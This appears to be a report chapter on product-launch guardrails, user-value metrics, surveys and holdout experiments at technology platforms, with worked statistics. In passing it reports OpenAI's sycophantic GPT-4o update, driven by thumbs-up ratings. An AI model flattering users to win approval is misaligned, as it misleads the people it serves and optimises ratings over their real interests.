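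Analysts who run many tests usually make each one stricter, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that guardrails don't need this correction when a change must pass every guardrail test to launch. If a change truly lowers one guardrail metric by the full tolerance, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric's test, and having to pass nine other tests as well can't raise its chance of launching.

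Adding guardrails does increase the chance of blocking a harmless change. If ten independent guardrail tests each have an 80% chance of passing such a change, the chance that it passes all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted rate of missed launches by the number of guardrails plus one. For an overall chance of 80%, the tests for the ten guardrails and the success metric each need a 98.2% chance of passing, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as a test designed for 80%. Real guardrails tend to move together, so the uncorrected chance would usually be higher than 11%, but the correction works however they are correlated.

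Airbnb's system is built around discussion between teams. Mixpanel's *Guardrail metrics* quotes the company's example of hiding the house rules at checkout, which might bring more bookings but lower ratings. The team that owns checkout would see only the bookings. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), an experiment can go to the other affected teams if a metric's estimated fall exceeds a threshold t, if the standard error is too large (for example, 0.8 × t or more), or if an especially sensitive metric such as revenue shows a statistically significant fall of any size.

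Suppose the standard error is exactly 0.8 × t. A harmless change then has an 11% chance of showing a fall larger than t and being flagged, while a change that truly lowers the metric by t has a 50% chance of not being flagged. A non-inferiority test on the same data would let through only 5% of such harmful changes, but it would also hold up about 65% of harmless ones. Airbnb's rule makes sense if a flag only prompts a discussion. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and teams eventually stopped roughly five of them.

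Airbnb also has a faster check for gross failures. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues explain in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* that the check uses near real-time results from only the first 24 hours of an experiment. It can catch a broken payment page but would miss a harm that builds up over weeks.

### More variants, more chances

Spotify's result about false positives applies to a single change with many guardrails, not to a company that tests many variants and launches the best of those that pass. If ten of Plaza's twenty variants each lower quality by the full tolerance, the chance that at least one passes its non-inferiority test is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The variants that lower quality may also be the ones that raise engagement most. If so, and one of them passes by chance, Plaza will probably launch it.

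In *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) measured how often this sort of selection goes wrong, using a simulator built from 3.1 million ride-hailing trips in New York. The simulated company has a limited budget for driver incentives and must choose which zones get them. Incentives draw some drivers away from neighbouring zones, so the plan with the most trips overall can leave people in poorly served areas waiting even longer. The guardrail limits the trips lost in the 46 zones with the longest waits.

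The naive rule picked the plan with the highest estimated gain among those whose estimated loss was within the tolerance. When only the poorly served zones suffered from losing drivers, this rule broke the guardrail in 16% of its selections. Accounting for uncertainty with confidence bounds that held for all candidate plans at once cut this to 0.7%. The company also had to estimate many plans' effects from data on similar but not identical situations, and allowing for the resulting bias cut the rate to 0.06%.

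When losing drivers hurt every zone, the naive rule broke the guardrail in only 0.8% of its selections, rather than 16%, because plans that harmed the poorly served zones also tended to reduce total trips. Naive selection is dangerous mainly when the company's gain and the protected group's loss go together, as they do in Plaza's late phase. The better method relies on an assumption about how effects spread between zones. When Kim and colleagues simulated spillovers between distant zones, which the method ignored, it broke the guardrail in more than half of its selections. Its guarantee also covers only one decision, not a series of launches.

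A team that keeps resubmitting the same idea gets extra chances in the same way. If a change worsens the metric by the full tolerance and the team tries ten slight variations, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse. Plaza could cap the number of attempts or make each test stricter (for ten attempts, dividing the 5% error rate by ten keeps the overall risk at 5%). It would have to decide what counts as the same idea, which is an engineering judgment, not a statistical one.

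Plaza could also require a second test on fresh users before a winner becomes the baseline. A change at the limit would then pass only 0.25% of the time, but a good change with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass both only 64% of the time. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that AutoLR wait for repeat evaluations before updating its offline baselines, unless there is an estimate of how much results vary between identical runs.

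### When tolerated losses add up

Suppose each of forty launches in a year lowers Plaza's quality score by 0.2%, just within the tolerance. Each launch becomes the baseline for the next, so the score falls by 7.7% over the year (0.998^40 = 0.923), even though no launch broke the rule.

Medical researchers call this problem biocreep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the standard one passes a non-inferiority trial, becomes the standard, and serves as the comparison for the next drug. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, took the tolerances from 174 trials and simulated which treatments would pass, assuming that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials are somewhat worse than the old ones. In the median trial, a treatment declared non-inferior had a 56% chance of being worse. The tests helped, but often not enough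 to keep treatments from getting worse on average. The same mechanism applies to software, although the 56% figure doesn't, because medical tolerances are far wider than Plaza's. Still, the tolerance in Alcain and colleagues' example isn't small. With standard errors like those in their experiments, a blocking threshold of 1% corresponds to a measured fall of about 0.9%, which reviewers could still approve.

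*A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the tolerance at least partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo. The equivalent for Plaza is to measure losses from a fixed starting point and limit their total. Call the permitted total B. If launch i changes quality by a fraction g_i, the company needs

(1 + g_1) × (1 + g_2) × … × (1 + g_N) ≥ 1 − B.

The simplest way to guarantee this is to give all N launches the same tolerance,

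τ = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N).

For a total of 2% and forty launches, τ is 0.05%, a quarter of Plaza's present tolerance. The number of users a test needs is proportional to 1/τ², so each test would need sixteen times as many users, and few companies could run tests that large.

A running account is cheaper. When changes are small, the product is close to one plus their sum, so Plaza can add up the measured effects of its launches and put a single confidence bound on the total. If each measurement has a standard error of s and the errors are independent, the condition after N launches is

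g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N − 1.645 × s × √N ≥ −B.

With s at 0.05% and forty launches, the allowance for noise is 0.52%. If Plaza had counted each launch at its own lower bound, noise alone would have used up 3.3%, more than the whole budget. Launches that improve quality should count in the company's favour, both for fairness and because forty launches with no effect would appear to use up about 0.8% if the account recorded only falls.

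Suppose that after 30 launches the account stands at −1.40%, and the next change has a measured effect of −0.10%. The change passes the test for a single launch, and the account's lower bound becomes −1.50% − 0.46% = −1.96%, so Plaza can launch it. A second identical change would bring the lower bound to −2.07%. Plaza would have to refuse that change or first launch something that raises quality, however large the change's engagement gain.

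The account will probably be too optimistic. Plaza launches only changes that passed the guardrail, so chance tends to make their measured effects on quality look better than the true ones. Some harms also grow after the test or appear only when changes combine. Plaza can check the total against a holdout group that received none of the launches. The starting point also matters, because biocreep can return if the budget resets every January. A company that loses 2% a year will be 18% down after ten years.

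### Shrinking estimates, fixing criteria and letting people say no

Shrinking an estimate means pulling it towards the average of past results, as Plaza did when it halved its winners' measured gains to allow for luck. A team that weighed the full measured gain against a loss of quality would have accepted twice as much loss as the real gain justified.

On a guardrail metric, though, shrinkage can hide harm. Suppose the true effects of past launches on quality were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and a noisy new test measures a fall of 0.3% with a standard error of 0.3%. Shrinkage reduces the estimated fall to 0.03% and raises the lower bound from −0.79% to −0.19%, so the change passes. This is correct if the new change resembles the old ones, but guardrails are meant to catch unusual changes. Alcain and colleagues acknowledge that a company using shrinkage needs much stronger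 evidence to block a harmful launch. They favour a version that barely shrinks extreme results, which would help catch disastrous losses but not a moderate loss in a noisy test. A cautious company could apply shrinkage only to gains.

These calculations protect people only if the team chooses the metric and the tolerance before seeing the results. Pre-registration means writing down the main metric, the guardrails, the tolerances and the length of the test beforehand. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a blog post about its decision rule, says that without a set rule for conflicting metrics, decisions often become ad hoc and vary widely between experiments. It also says the rule won't suit every case, for example when a decision depends on something outside the experiment.

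A good launch rule can treat missing evidence as a reason to wait. In the auction paper, the best pricing policy raised revenue by 47.7% when replayed on old auctions. Several simpler rules would have allowed its launch, but the full rule called for a live test because nobody had seen how bidders would react to the new prices. This doesn't show that a launch would have gone badly, because the full rule requires a live test before any launch and old data could hardly have led to a different decision.

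Fixed criteria restrict the use of judgment, which is also useful. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up thought it appropriate for decision-makers to adjust an estimate when they know how a new experiment differs from past ones. One compromise is to let decision-makers block a launch that meets the criteria but not approve one that fails them. OpenAI adopted part of this after its sycophantic update to GPT-4o by promising that qualitative evidence alone could block a launch. Such a veto is the only constraint described here that can catch a harm nobody has turned into a metric. A senior person could also use it to block changes they merely dislike, so whoever uses it should have to give written reasons.

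People whose bonuses depend on a launch shouldn't be the ones applying these rules to it. A team can pass a guardrail by choosing a generous tolerance or understating the noise, so Alcain and colleagues want a central board to set the thresholds and standardise the calculations. Airbnb's review includes the teams that the launch would hurt. However, those teams have their own targets, and nobody represents users when a harm to them falls outside every team's metrics. The case for independent review is based on reasoning about incentives, because none of these companies has published a comparison of launches with and without it.

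### What strict rules block, and whom they protect

Rules like these do stop good changes, as people who build products object, and the loss can be large. In the ride-hailing simulation, the safest method kept the existing plan in about a quarter of runs and gained 43% fewer trips on average than the naive rule. Users also lose when a company holds back a better ranker. In Plaza's early years, when most of its engagement gains came from relevance, a strict quality guardrail would mostly have slowed improvements.

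Much of this drawback comes from a shortage of data. Kim and colleagues' method kept the existing plan 76% of the time with one month of simulated data, but only 4% of the time with two years. A company can also use fewer guardrails, or treat a failed test as a reason to collect more data. It makes sense to be strictest about changes that are hard to undo, or whose gains come from something other than relevance.

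A more serious objection is that guardrails often protect the company. In Spotify's published example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, so neither metric measures whether a listener would be happier with less of both. Airbnb reserves its most sensitive check for metrics such as revenue. Alcain and colleagues give response times and server errors as examples of metrics that a company should never trade away.

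An engagement guardrail can even work against users. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time only at first, but a 0.2% limit on lost watch time, for example, would have stopped it. At Facebook, Zuckerberg's condition that repairs to the feed must not reduce MSI much was in effect an engagement guardrail. The same formulas apply to any metric. For a change meant to improve quality, Plaza could make quality the main metric and days active the guardrail, allow a larger temporary fall in days active, and run the test long enough to see whether people come back.

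## What should a launch dashboard measure?

A guardrail protects users only against losses in what it measures, and most of the metrics on Plaza's dashboard measure behaviour. Plaza could add measures that are closer to user value. It could ask people what they thought of a post, a visit or the whole product, and it could also use data it already holds, such as the time of day. Each of these measures has a bias, and a team could improve its results on any of them without improving the product.

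| Measure | What it captures | Sensitivity to one launch | Main bias | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item survey ("Was this post worth your time?") | Users' judgment of single posts | Good, with enough answers | Misses the cost of a long visit | Reword the question until the launch looks good |
| Session survey | How the last visit went | Moderate | Only people who come back can answer | Ask mostly after short, pleasant visits |
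| User survey (satisfaction, well-being) | The overall experience | Poor | Life outside the app affects the answers | Survey too few people to detect a loss |
| Reports of bad experiences | Specific harms that users notice | Fair, for narrow questions | Memory, and differing definitions | Make the harm harder to notice |
| Content-quality score | How raters or software judge posts | High, since every view has a score | Reflects the raters' taste | Promote posts that fool the classifier |
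| Regret | Users' later view of their own use | Probably poor | Embarrassment and press coverage | Ask about the posts and not the hours |
| Night-time use | Use that may cost people sleep | High | Counts night workers too | Move use to just before the cut-off |
| Very heavy use | Possible loss of control | Fair | Counts people who work on the app or love it | Keep people just under the threshold |

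### One post at a time

In an item survey, a platform asks a small random sample of users about a post. Because the platform chooses whom to ask, this avoids a weakness of likes and "not interested" clicks, which come mostly from a small share of users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up already used such surveys. They seem to be rarer elsewhere. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary based partly on talks with product managers, reports that companies often survey general sentiment but don't use the answers to improve feeds, because surveys take careful work, give noisy results and annoy people.

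A platform can also train a model on the answers and use its predictions in ranking. Facebook (2020) said its ranking models can include answers to the "worth your time" question. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test that year, views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so people's answers apparently contained information that predicted clicks and comments had missed. The result doesn't show whether people liked their feeds better, and 15 days is too short to tell whether they kept using Facebook.

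A later Facebook analysis, from 2022, found negative feedback useful for ranking, even though people gave only about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. When Facebook used small signals, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, to predict dislikes and rank posts, survey scores for "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and scores for "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. The survey gains are better evidence than a rise in the signal itself would have been, because Facebook trained the model on clicks and checked it with surveys.

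Predicted answers are still a poor substitute for real ones on a dashboard. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the two, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in what people answer. Plaza should show its launch reviewers real answers and use the predictions only in the ranker.

Survey results depend heavily on wording. Several workshop participants had found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. "Worth your time" is also a low bar, and most people give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. A team could justify a launch the same way,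 which is a reason to settle the wording before the test.

A survey about individual items can mislead in two ways, even when users answer truthfully. If Plaza samples views at random, someone who sees 500 posts a day is 50 times as likely to be asked as someone who sees ten, so Plaza has to reweight the answers to count each person equally. Item ratings can also miss regret about the whole session, because a user can rate forty videos in a row as worth thirty seconds each and still wish they had gone to bed after the tenth.

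### Broad questions and narrow ones

Survey questions about the whole product would cover those extra thirty videos, but the answers rarely change. Two platforms told the workshop that they used satisfaction surveys to judge launches or long-term progress, and participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably. Facebook's surveys about its 2018 ranking change had the same problem.

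One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can reduce how often strangers send teenagers unwanted messages, but raising teenagers' general well-being is much harder. Suppose 10% of Plaza's teenagers get an unwanted message each week and a new filter halves that. A survey asking about such messages would detect the fall of 5 percentage points with a thousand or so teenagers in each group. If the filter raises well-being by 0.1 standard deviations for the 5% of teenagers it helps, the average rises by only 0.005 standard deviations, as in the earlier diet-video example, and a survey would almost certainly miss it.

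Broad measures can move if the change is big enough. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank three platforms at once for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. People given one of five alternative rankings scored lower on average than the control group on an index of affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other political side. Few launches change that much, so Plaza should save broad questions for large redesigns and long comparisons. Session surveys are a compromise that one platform recommended.

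Meta has asked large numbers of users narrow questions about bad experiences. Its "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" (TRIPS) asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. A second survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), went to almost 240,000 Instagram users, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Instagram (2024) explained in slides on the 2021 results, made public through a court case, that TRIPS focused on violations of its rules, whereas BEEF also covered experiences that broke no rule, such as feeling worse about yourself because of other people's posts.

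Each person got five of the BEEF survey's 22 questions, chosen at random, and 51.6% reported at least one of their five problems in the past week. The share would have been higher with all 22 questions. The survey also compared ordinary users with a holdout group, with enough people to detect a difference of one percentage point. The slides report three significant differences: ordinary users were less likely to have seen violent images that bothered them, less likely to have had trouble posting, and more likely to worry about their data. If half a year of work produced so few detectable differences, a single launch will rarely produce one.

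A yes-or-no question can also miss improvements. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe but not less common. Measuring how often a problem happens can also change its rank. "Too many political posts" ranked twelfth among BEEF's problems by the share of people who reported it, but seventh once Instagram accounted for how often it happened to them.

Companies dispute what such numbers mean. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). A Meta spokesman added that the 19% in the headline came from a survey and not from a review of posts. The two methods can give very different numbers without either being wrong. If one view in 5,000 contains unwanted nudity and a teenager sees 1,000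 posts a week, the chance of meeting at least one such post is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 = 18%.

A company could then say that 0.02% of views contain nudity, while nearly a fifth of its teenagers see some every week.

Self-reports are flawed because people forget, misdate events and disagree about what counts as bullying. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, wrote in notes released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) that the historical TRIPS numbers were within the range of BEEF's findings. That suggests the answers are stable, but the surveys shared some questions and so would have shared some errors. In an A/B test, errors that affect both groups equally mostly cancel out, so a survey that poorly measures how common bullying is can still be a decent guide to whether a launch increased it. The comparison fails if the launch changes what people notice. For example, a new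 warning label on nude images could raise the number of reports while fewer people see the images.

### Measures that need no survey

Content-quality scores cover every view, so they respond quickly, but they miss context. Software that looks for insults can't easily tell a joke between friends from harassment, because how a person experiences a message depends on who sent it. Looking at who likes a post can make the scores less dependent on raters' taste. In 2020 Facebook found that comments engaging a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those engaging only one side, with less bullying and more respectful language.

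Night-time use is easy to measure and can reveal a failure that would look like a success in a campaign's own metrics, such as video views. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. The platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

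Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. When those people responded to the reminders, the recommender got new data and kept recommending similar videos. If they are right, the feed got better at matching people's tastes, which illustrates that late-night use is a proxy for lost sleep and doesn't directly measure harm. A person watching at 3 a.m. may work nights. But a significant rise in late-night use should at least stop a launch until someone has looked into it.

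To track very heavy use, Plaza needs a fixed threshold, such as five hours a day. The top 1% of users always contains 1% of users, so Plaza can't tell from the size of that group whether heavy use is spreading. But a team can meet a threshold target by holding people at four hours and fifty minutes. Plaza could report both the share of users above the threshold and the hours spent by the top 1%.

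Regret is the measure that comes closest to the reflective self in the two-selves model. In *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) suggest outside surveys of regret as a check on whether platforms serve people's long-term preferences. They cite a 2024 Harris poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. Someone can wish TikTok didn't exist and still have good reason to use it while all their friends do, and retention can't measure that kind of harm. But survey answers also depend on what people have read about TikTok, and Plaza can't use them to decide whether to launch a new reply weight.

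### Whose average?

Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Suppose a launch makes bullying 10% more common among the tenth of Plaza's users who are under 18 and has no effect on anyone else. The dashboard shows a rise of 1%. If the standard error is also 1%, the test has only a 17% chance of finding a significant effect.

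Among the under-18s the effect is ten times as large, but the standard error is only about 3.2 times as large (√10), because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Looking at this group alone puts the result 3.2 standard errors from zero, as far as it would be if Plaza had run the whole test on ten times as many people. Plaza can check twenty groups, raise the significance threshold to about 3.0 standard errors to allow for the twenty comparisons, and still have a better than even chance of catching the harm.

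Instagram's survey shows how much age and sex can matter. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts, but more boys than girls reported being bullied (14.4% and 8.6%). Instagram asked for age at the end of the survey and got it from only 67.5% of respondents, and people who abandon a survey may differ from those who finish it. It also lacked usable gender data for more than a quarter of respondents.

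Moehring and colleagues want platforms to report results by demographic group and by intensity of use, such as for the top 10% or 1% of users. Intensity also matters because short tests miss occasional users and oversample very active ones, a problem Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias.

Splitting users by age and intensity finds harm only in groups that someone thought to check. LinkedIn, the professional network, has used an inequality index that needs no groups. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how it applied the Atkinson index, which economists use for incomes, to measures such as visits. For a metric x,

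A = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x),

where ε expresses how much the company dislikes inequality. The index is 0 when everyone has the same x and rises towards 1 as a few people account for more of the total. To choose ε, LinkedIn's researchers ask decision-makers to imagine that half the members account for 95% of visits, and to name the share of all visits they would give up to bring that down to 70%. An answer of 25% corresponds to an ε of about 0.5.

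Suppose ten Plaza users make ten visits each. After a launch, nine of them make eleven visits and the tenth makes one, so the average is still ten. With ε at 0.5, the Atkinson index of inequality rises from 0 to 0.048. A manager with that level of aversion to inequality would rather lose 4.8% of every user's visits than launch the change.

Every month, a LinkedIn team met the owners of the experiments that had most increased or most reduced inequality. The effects were often unintended. In one case, a team promoted a feature without reducing average use of anything else on the site, but inequality rose and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the feature.

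A later LinkedIn tool compares named groups. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes an alert about a set of more than 100 experiments meant to increase visits. The changes had raised job views and page views overall, compared with the 2% of members who got none of them, but had also widened the gap between men and women. A search through 15 characteristics traced the wider gap to people who had rarely used the site. Among them, men came back more and women visited less. By January 2022, after more changes, the difference had faded, so a company that checked only the final result would have missed it.

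Both tools measure equality, which isn't the same as benefit. For two groups, Friedberg and colleagues' statistic is 4 × (s − ½)², where s is one group's share of the sum of the two groups' averages. If men average 6 visits and women 4, s is 0.4 and the statistic is 0.040. If a launch cuts those averages to 5 and 3.9, the statistic falls to 0.015, which looks like an improvement although both groups visit less. LinkedIn found that notifications reduce inequality because they bring back the least active members. On Plaza, an inequality index based on visits would therefore reward a team for pestering people who had decided to leave. It is safer to apply the index to a measure of user value.

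### Which numbers people act on

A team works on the two or three numbers its managers judge it by, even if its dashboard shows sixty. Many technology companies give teams "objectives and key results", meaning a goal and a few measurable results to reach within a quarter or a year. Moehring and colleagues note that pay and recognition may depend on these results. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary, staff targets at companies that rely on advertising often track engagement, and bonuses and promotions depend on those targets. The commentary cites no internal documents for this, though Tom Cunningham described similar team targets in *Ranking by engagement*.

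Suppose Plaza's feed team earns its bonus on days active, with "worth your time" as a guardrail. The guardrail can stop a bad launch, but it gives nobody a reason to spend a month on a change that would make posts more worthwhile. If an engineer builds one anyway and days active doesn't change, the work earns the engineer no credit at the next review. Over a year, nearly all the ideas Plaza tests will be aimed at raising days active.

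Targets can determine what a company measures. Instagram asked its holdout group about a problem only if a team was working on that problem in the first half of 2021. It asked only ordinary users about other problems, so it had no comparison group and learned how common those problems were but not whether its launches had made them worse.

It is hard to reward people for preventing harm. New America's *Meta's Missteps*, a reading of leaked documents, concludes that Meta reacted quickly to technical failures and bad press but did not reward the work of anticipating problems. Leaked complaints probably come from the more frustrated staff, but the problem isn't specific to Meta. In a six-month review, managers can easily credit an engineer with 0.3% more active days but can hardly credit one with preventing a scandal.

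### Publishing the scorecard

Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms publish the metrics they use to evaluate their recommender system teams. Outsiders could learn more about a company's priorities from these metrics than from a full list of everything it tracks, which would be "a sea of information" with no indication of which numbers matter. If a team's published metrics always measured engagement and never satisfaction or harm, that alone would be a warning. Moehring and colleagues also expect companies to choose better targets once they have to publish them.

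Under the second part of the proposal, platforms would publish how they measure long-term user value, including the calculation, the groups of users and the time period. Companies could choose their own measure, which leaves a large gap. The report lists daily active use among the acceptable approaches, so a company could comply by publishing the metric it already uses. Outside surveys, which need no data from the platform, could show whether the chosen measure matches what users say about their experience.

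Companies can reasonably object that publishing team targets would tell competitors about features that haven't launched yet. Moehring and colleagues propose publication by default, with exceptions where the authorities find a need for secrecy. Delaying publication might work better than granting exceptions, because last year's targets reveal much less about next quarter's products and still show what the company paid people to do.

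False reporting is harder to deal with. A company could judge its teams by one set of metrics and publish another, and outsiders would have no way to tell, so the proposal recommends independent audits. An auditor who read only the official targets could miss the deception, since a manager can list five metrics and base promotions on only one. Comparing a sample of bonuses and promotions with the published list would be a stronger but more intrusive check.

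### When the survey becomes the target

If Plaza starts rewarding teams for "worth your time" scores, it may repeat the mistake it made with engagement. OpenAI's sycophantic update shows the risk, because the thumbs-up ratings behind it were, like these scores, users' own judgments of single items.

The earlier example of relevance and compulsion shows when this happens. There, user value was u = r − 2c, and selecting on engagement, r + c, hurt users once the relevance gains ran low. Suppose people partly notice compulsion when they answer a survey, and that some changes improve their answers without making the feed any better for them:

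survey score s = r − c + f.

The term f might come from showing the question just after a friend's good news, which does no harm. It might also come from flattery, which costs users something, so let u = r − 2c − k × f. The user value that Plaza can expect per unit of survey score is then

slope = (Var(r) + 2 Var(c) − k × Var(f)) / (Var(r) + Var(c) + Var(f)).

| | f costs users nothing (k = 0) | f costs users as much as it adds to the score (k = 1) |
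|---|---|---|
| All three variances are 0.01 | +1.0 | +0.67 |
| Variances of r and c fall to 0.001 | +0.25 | −0.58 |

In the first row, selecting on the survey helps users in both cases, whereas selecting on engagement would have a slope of −0.5. In the second row, teams have used up most of the real improvements, and what remains is mainly tricks for getting better survey answers. The survey then becomes nearly useless if those tricks are harmless and damaging if they aren't. So optimising a survey score carries the same risk as optimising engagement, but it helps users at first and goes wrong later.

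People may also change their answers when the answers have consequences. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) studies how volunteers on Twitter (now X) rate notes that correct misleading posts. After the company introduced a "Rating Impact" score for raters in September 2022, raters with minority views moved towards the majority, and the platform's model predicted new ratings less accurately. The paper compares ratings before and after the change without a control group, so other changes at Twitter that autumn could have contributed. Plaza's survey is less vulnerable to this problem, because respondents gain nothing from a particular answer and can't choose to be asked. Reports and "not interested" clicks are more vulnerable because anyone can use them to bury an opponent's posts, so some platforms cap their influence.

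Plaza can delay the decline by keeping some questions out of both the ranker and the team targets. If "worth your time" rises for a year while answers to a reserved question, such as "Do you wish you had spent less time here today?", get worse, the teams have probably learned to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Once a manager ties someone's bonus to the reserved question, Plaza will need a new one.

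## What can holdout groups reveal, and how should they be run?

When Plaza launched its reply weight of 5, it left 1% of users on the old weight of 2. If it compares the two groups again after a year, it will learn whether the early gain in days active lasted. Both groups received Plaza's other forty launches that year, so to learn what those did, it has to keep some users off all forty.

| Holdout | What the held-out users miss | Question it answers |
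|---|---|---|
| One feature | A single launch, or one system such as ranking or advertising | Does this effect last, grow or reverse? |
| One team's launches (cumulative) | Everything the team launches in a quarter or half-year | How much did the team's work change the metrics in total? |
| Whole platform | Everything that any team launches | Are users better off than they would be with last year's product? |

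A holdout for a single feature can expose false successes, but it can also reveal benefits that take months to appear. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from a company that sells testing software, describes a Facebook test that invited people watching a game stream to join the streamer's community. After four weeks, more people had joined communities but the business metrics hadn't changed. The team launched the feature anyway and kept a small holdout. Four months later, comparison with the holdout showed a double-digit increase in the main metrics.

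According to Statsig, most product teams on Facebook's main app used cumulative holdouts. Each team kept 1–5% of users off everything it launched for six months, compared them with everyone else, then released them and drew a new group. Spotify's *Lesson 4*, from a course on its testing software, instead recommends ending a holdout by giving half of the held-out users the whole quarter's changes at once and comparing them with the other half for three to four weeks. Both halves start the comparison with the same history, but the effects have little time to develop. If the gap between the current and lasting effect on daily active users halves each month, a 30-day comparison measures on average only 28% of the lasting effect.

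The total effect measured by a holdout is often smaller than the sum of the separate test results, partly because of the winner's curse. Eppo, another software vendor, says that when the gap is large, interactions between launches are rarely the cause. But Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports cases in which launches that looked good individually did harm together, and attributes this to interactions. It gives no figures, and effects that reversed after the tests ended would produce the same pattern.

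A cumulative result doesn't show how much each launch contributed. To separate the effects of two launches, Plaza would need four groups: one with neither change, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Forty launches can be combined in about a trillion ways, and the holdout compares only two of these, no launches and all forty. A total gain of 2% could come from forty small improvements, or from one launch that gained 5% and others that together lost 3%. Sigerson and colleagues list isolating the long-term effects of individual refinements as an open problem.

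### Twitter's chronological feed

The two best-documented long-running holdouts each withheld one system from users. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a reverse-chronological feed. It assigned new accounts to the group as they joined and kept them there for the life of the account. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed.

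They measured how much ranking increased the audience for a set of tweets:

amplification = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1.

If a party's tweets reach 3% of ranked users and 1% of chronological users, their amplification is 200%. In six of seven countries, the main right-wing party's tweets were amplified significantly more than the main left-wing party's; in Germany, the difference was not significant. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Contrary to a common belief, far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

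Outsiders learned from this that ranking had unequal political effects, but not why. They also learned little about whether users were better off, because the study measured whose tweets people saw. A later audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked readers about the tweets. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's engagement ranking showed people tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left them feeling worse about their political opponents.

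Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranked feed, and it routinely tested its models' predictions on the chronological holdout group when deciding what to deploy. By 2020 the study was therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranking that Twitter had partly tuned using data from the holdout group.

### Facebook without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no ads in the news feeds of 0.5% of its users. It assigns people at random when they join and never reassigns them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to measure how the ads affect users' welfare.

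In 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some of whom saw ads on Facebook and some of whom didn't. Each person got a random offer of between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. The researchers later emailed a random few of those who had accepted and paid the ones who stayed away, so people had a reason to answer honestly. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated the price at which half would refuse. It was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

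People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so ads would have looked clearly bad for the product if Meta had scored this holdout on time spent. But the researchers found no significant difference in how much people would accept to give up Facebook. The study doesn't explain the gap. Ads may, for example, send people to other sites or replace posts that would have held them longer.

The study found no significant difference, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of $3.06 a month for people with ads to a gain of $1.25. Facebook's average monthly revenue per user at the time was $3.18 worldwide and $16.10 in the United States and Canada. The study therefore can't rule out that ads cost the typical surveyed user nearly as much as Facebook earned from its average user worldwide. It also can't show what would happen if nobody saw ads, since that would change which products and posts exist.

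Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The results became public about a decade after the holdout began. The study answered a useful question carefully, but outsiders got that answer only after Meta decided to help them investigate it.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

Moehring and colleagues want such experiments to be compulsory and to cover a platform's whole design. Their proposal in *Better Feeds* has these parts:

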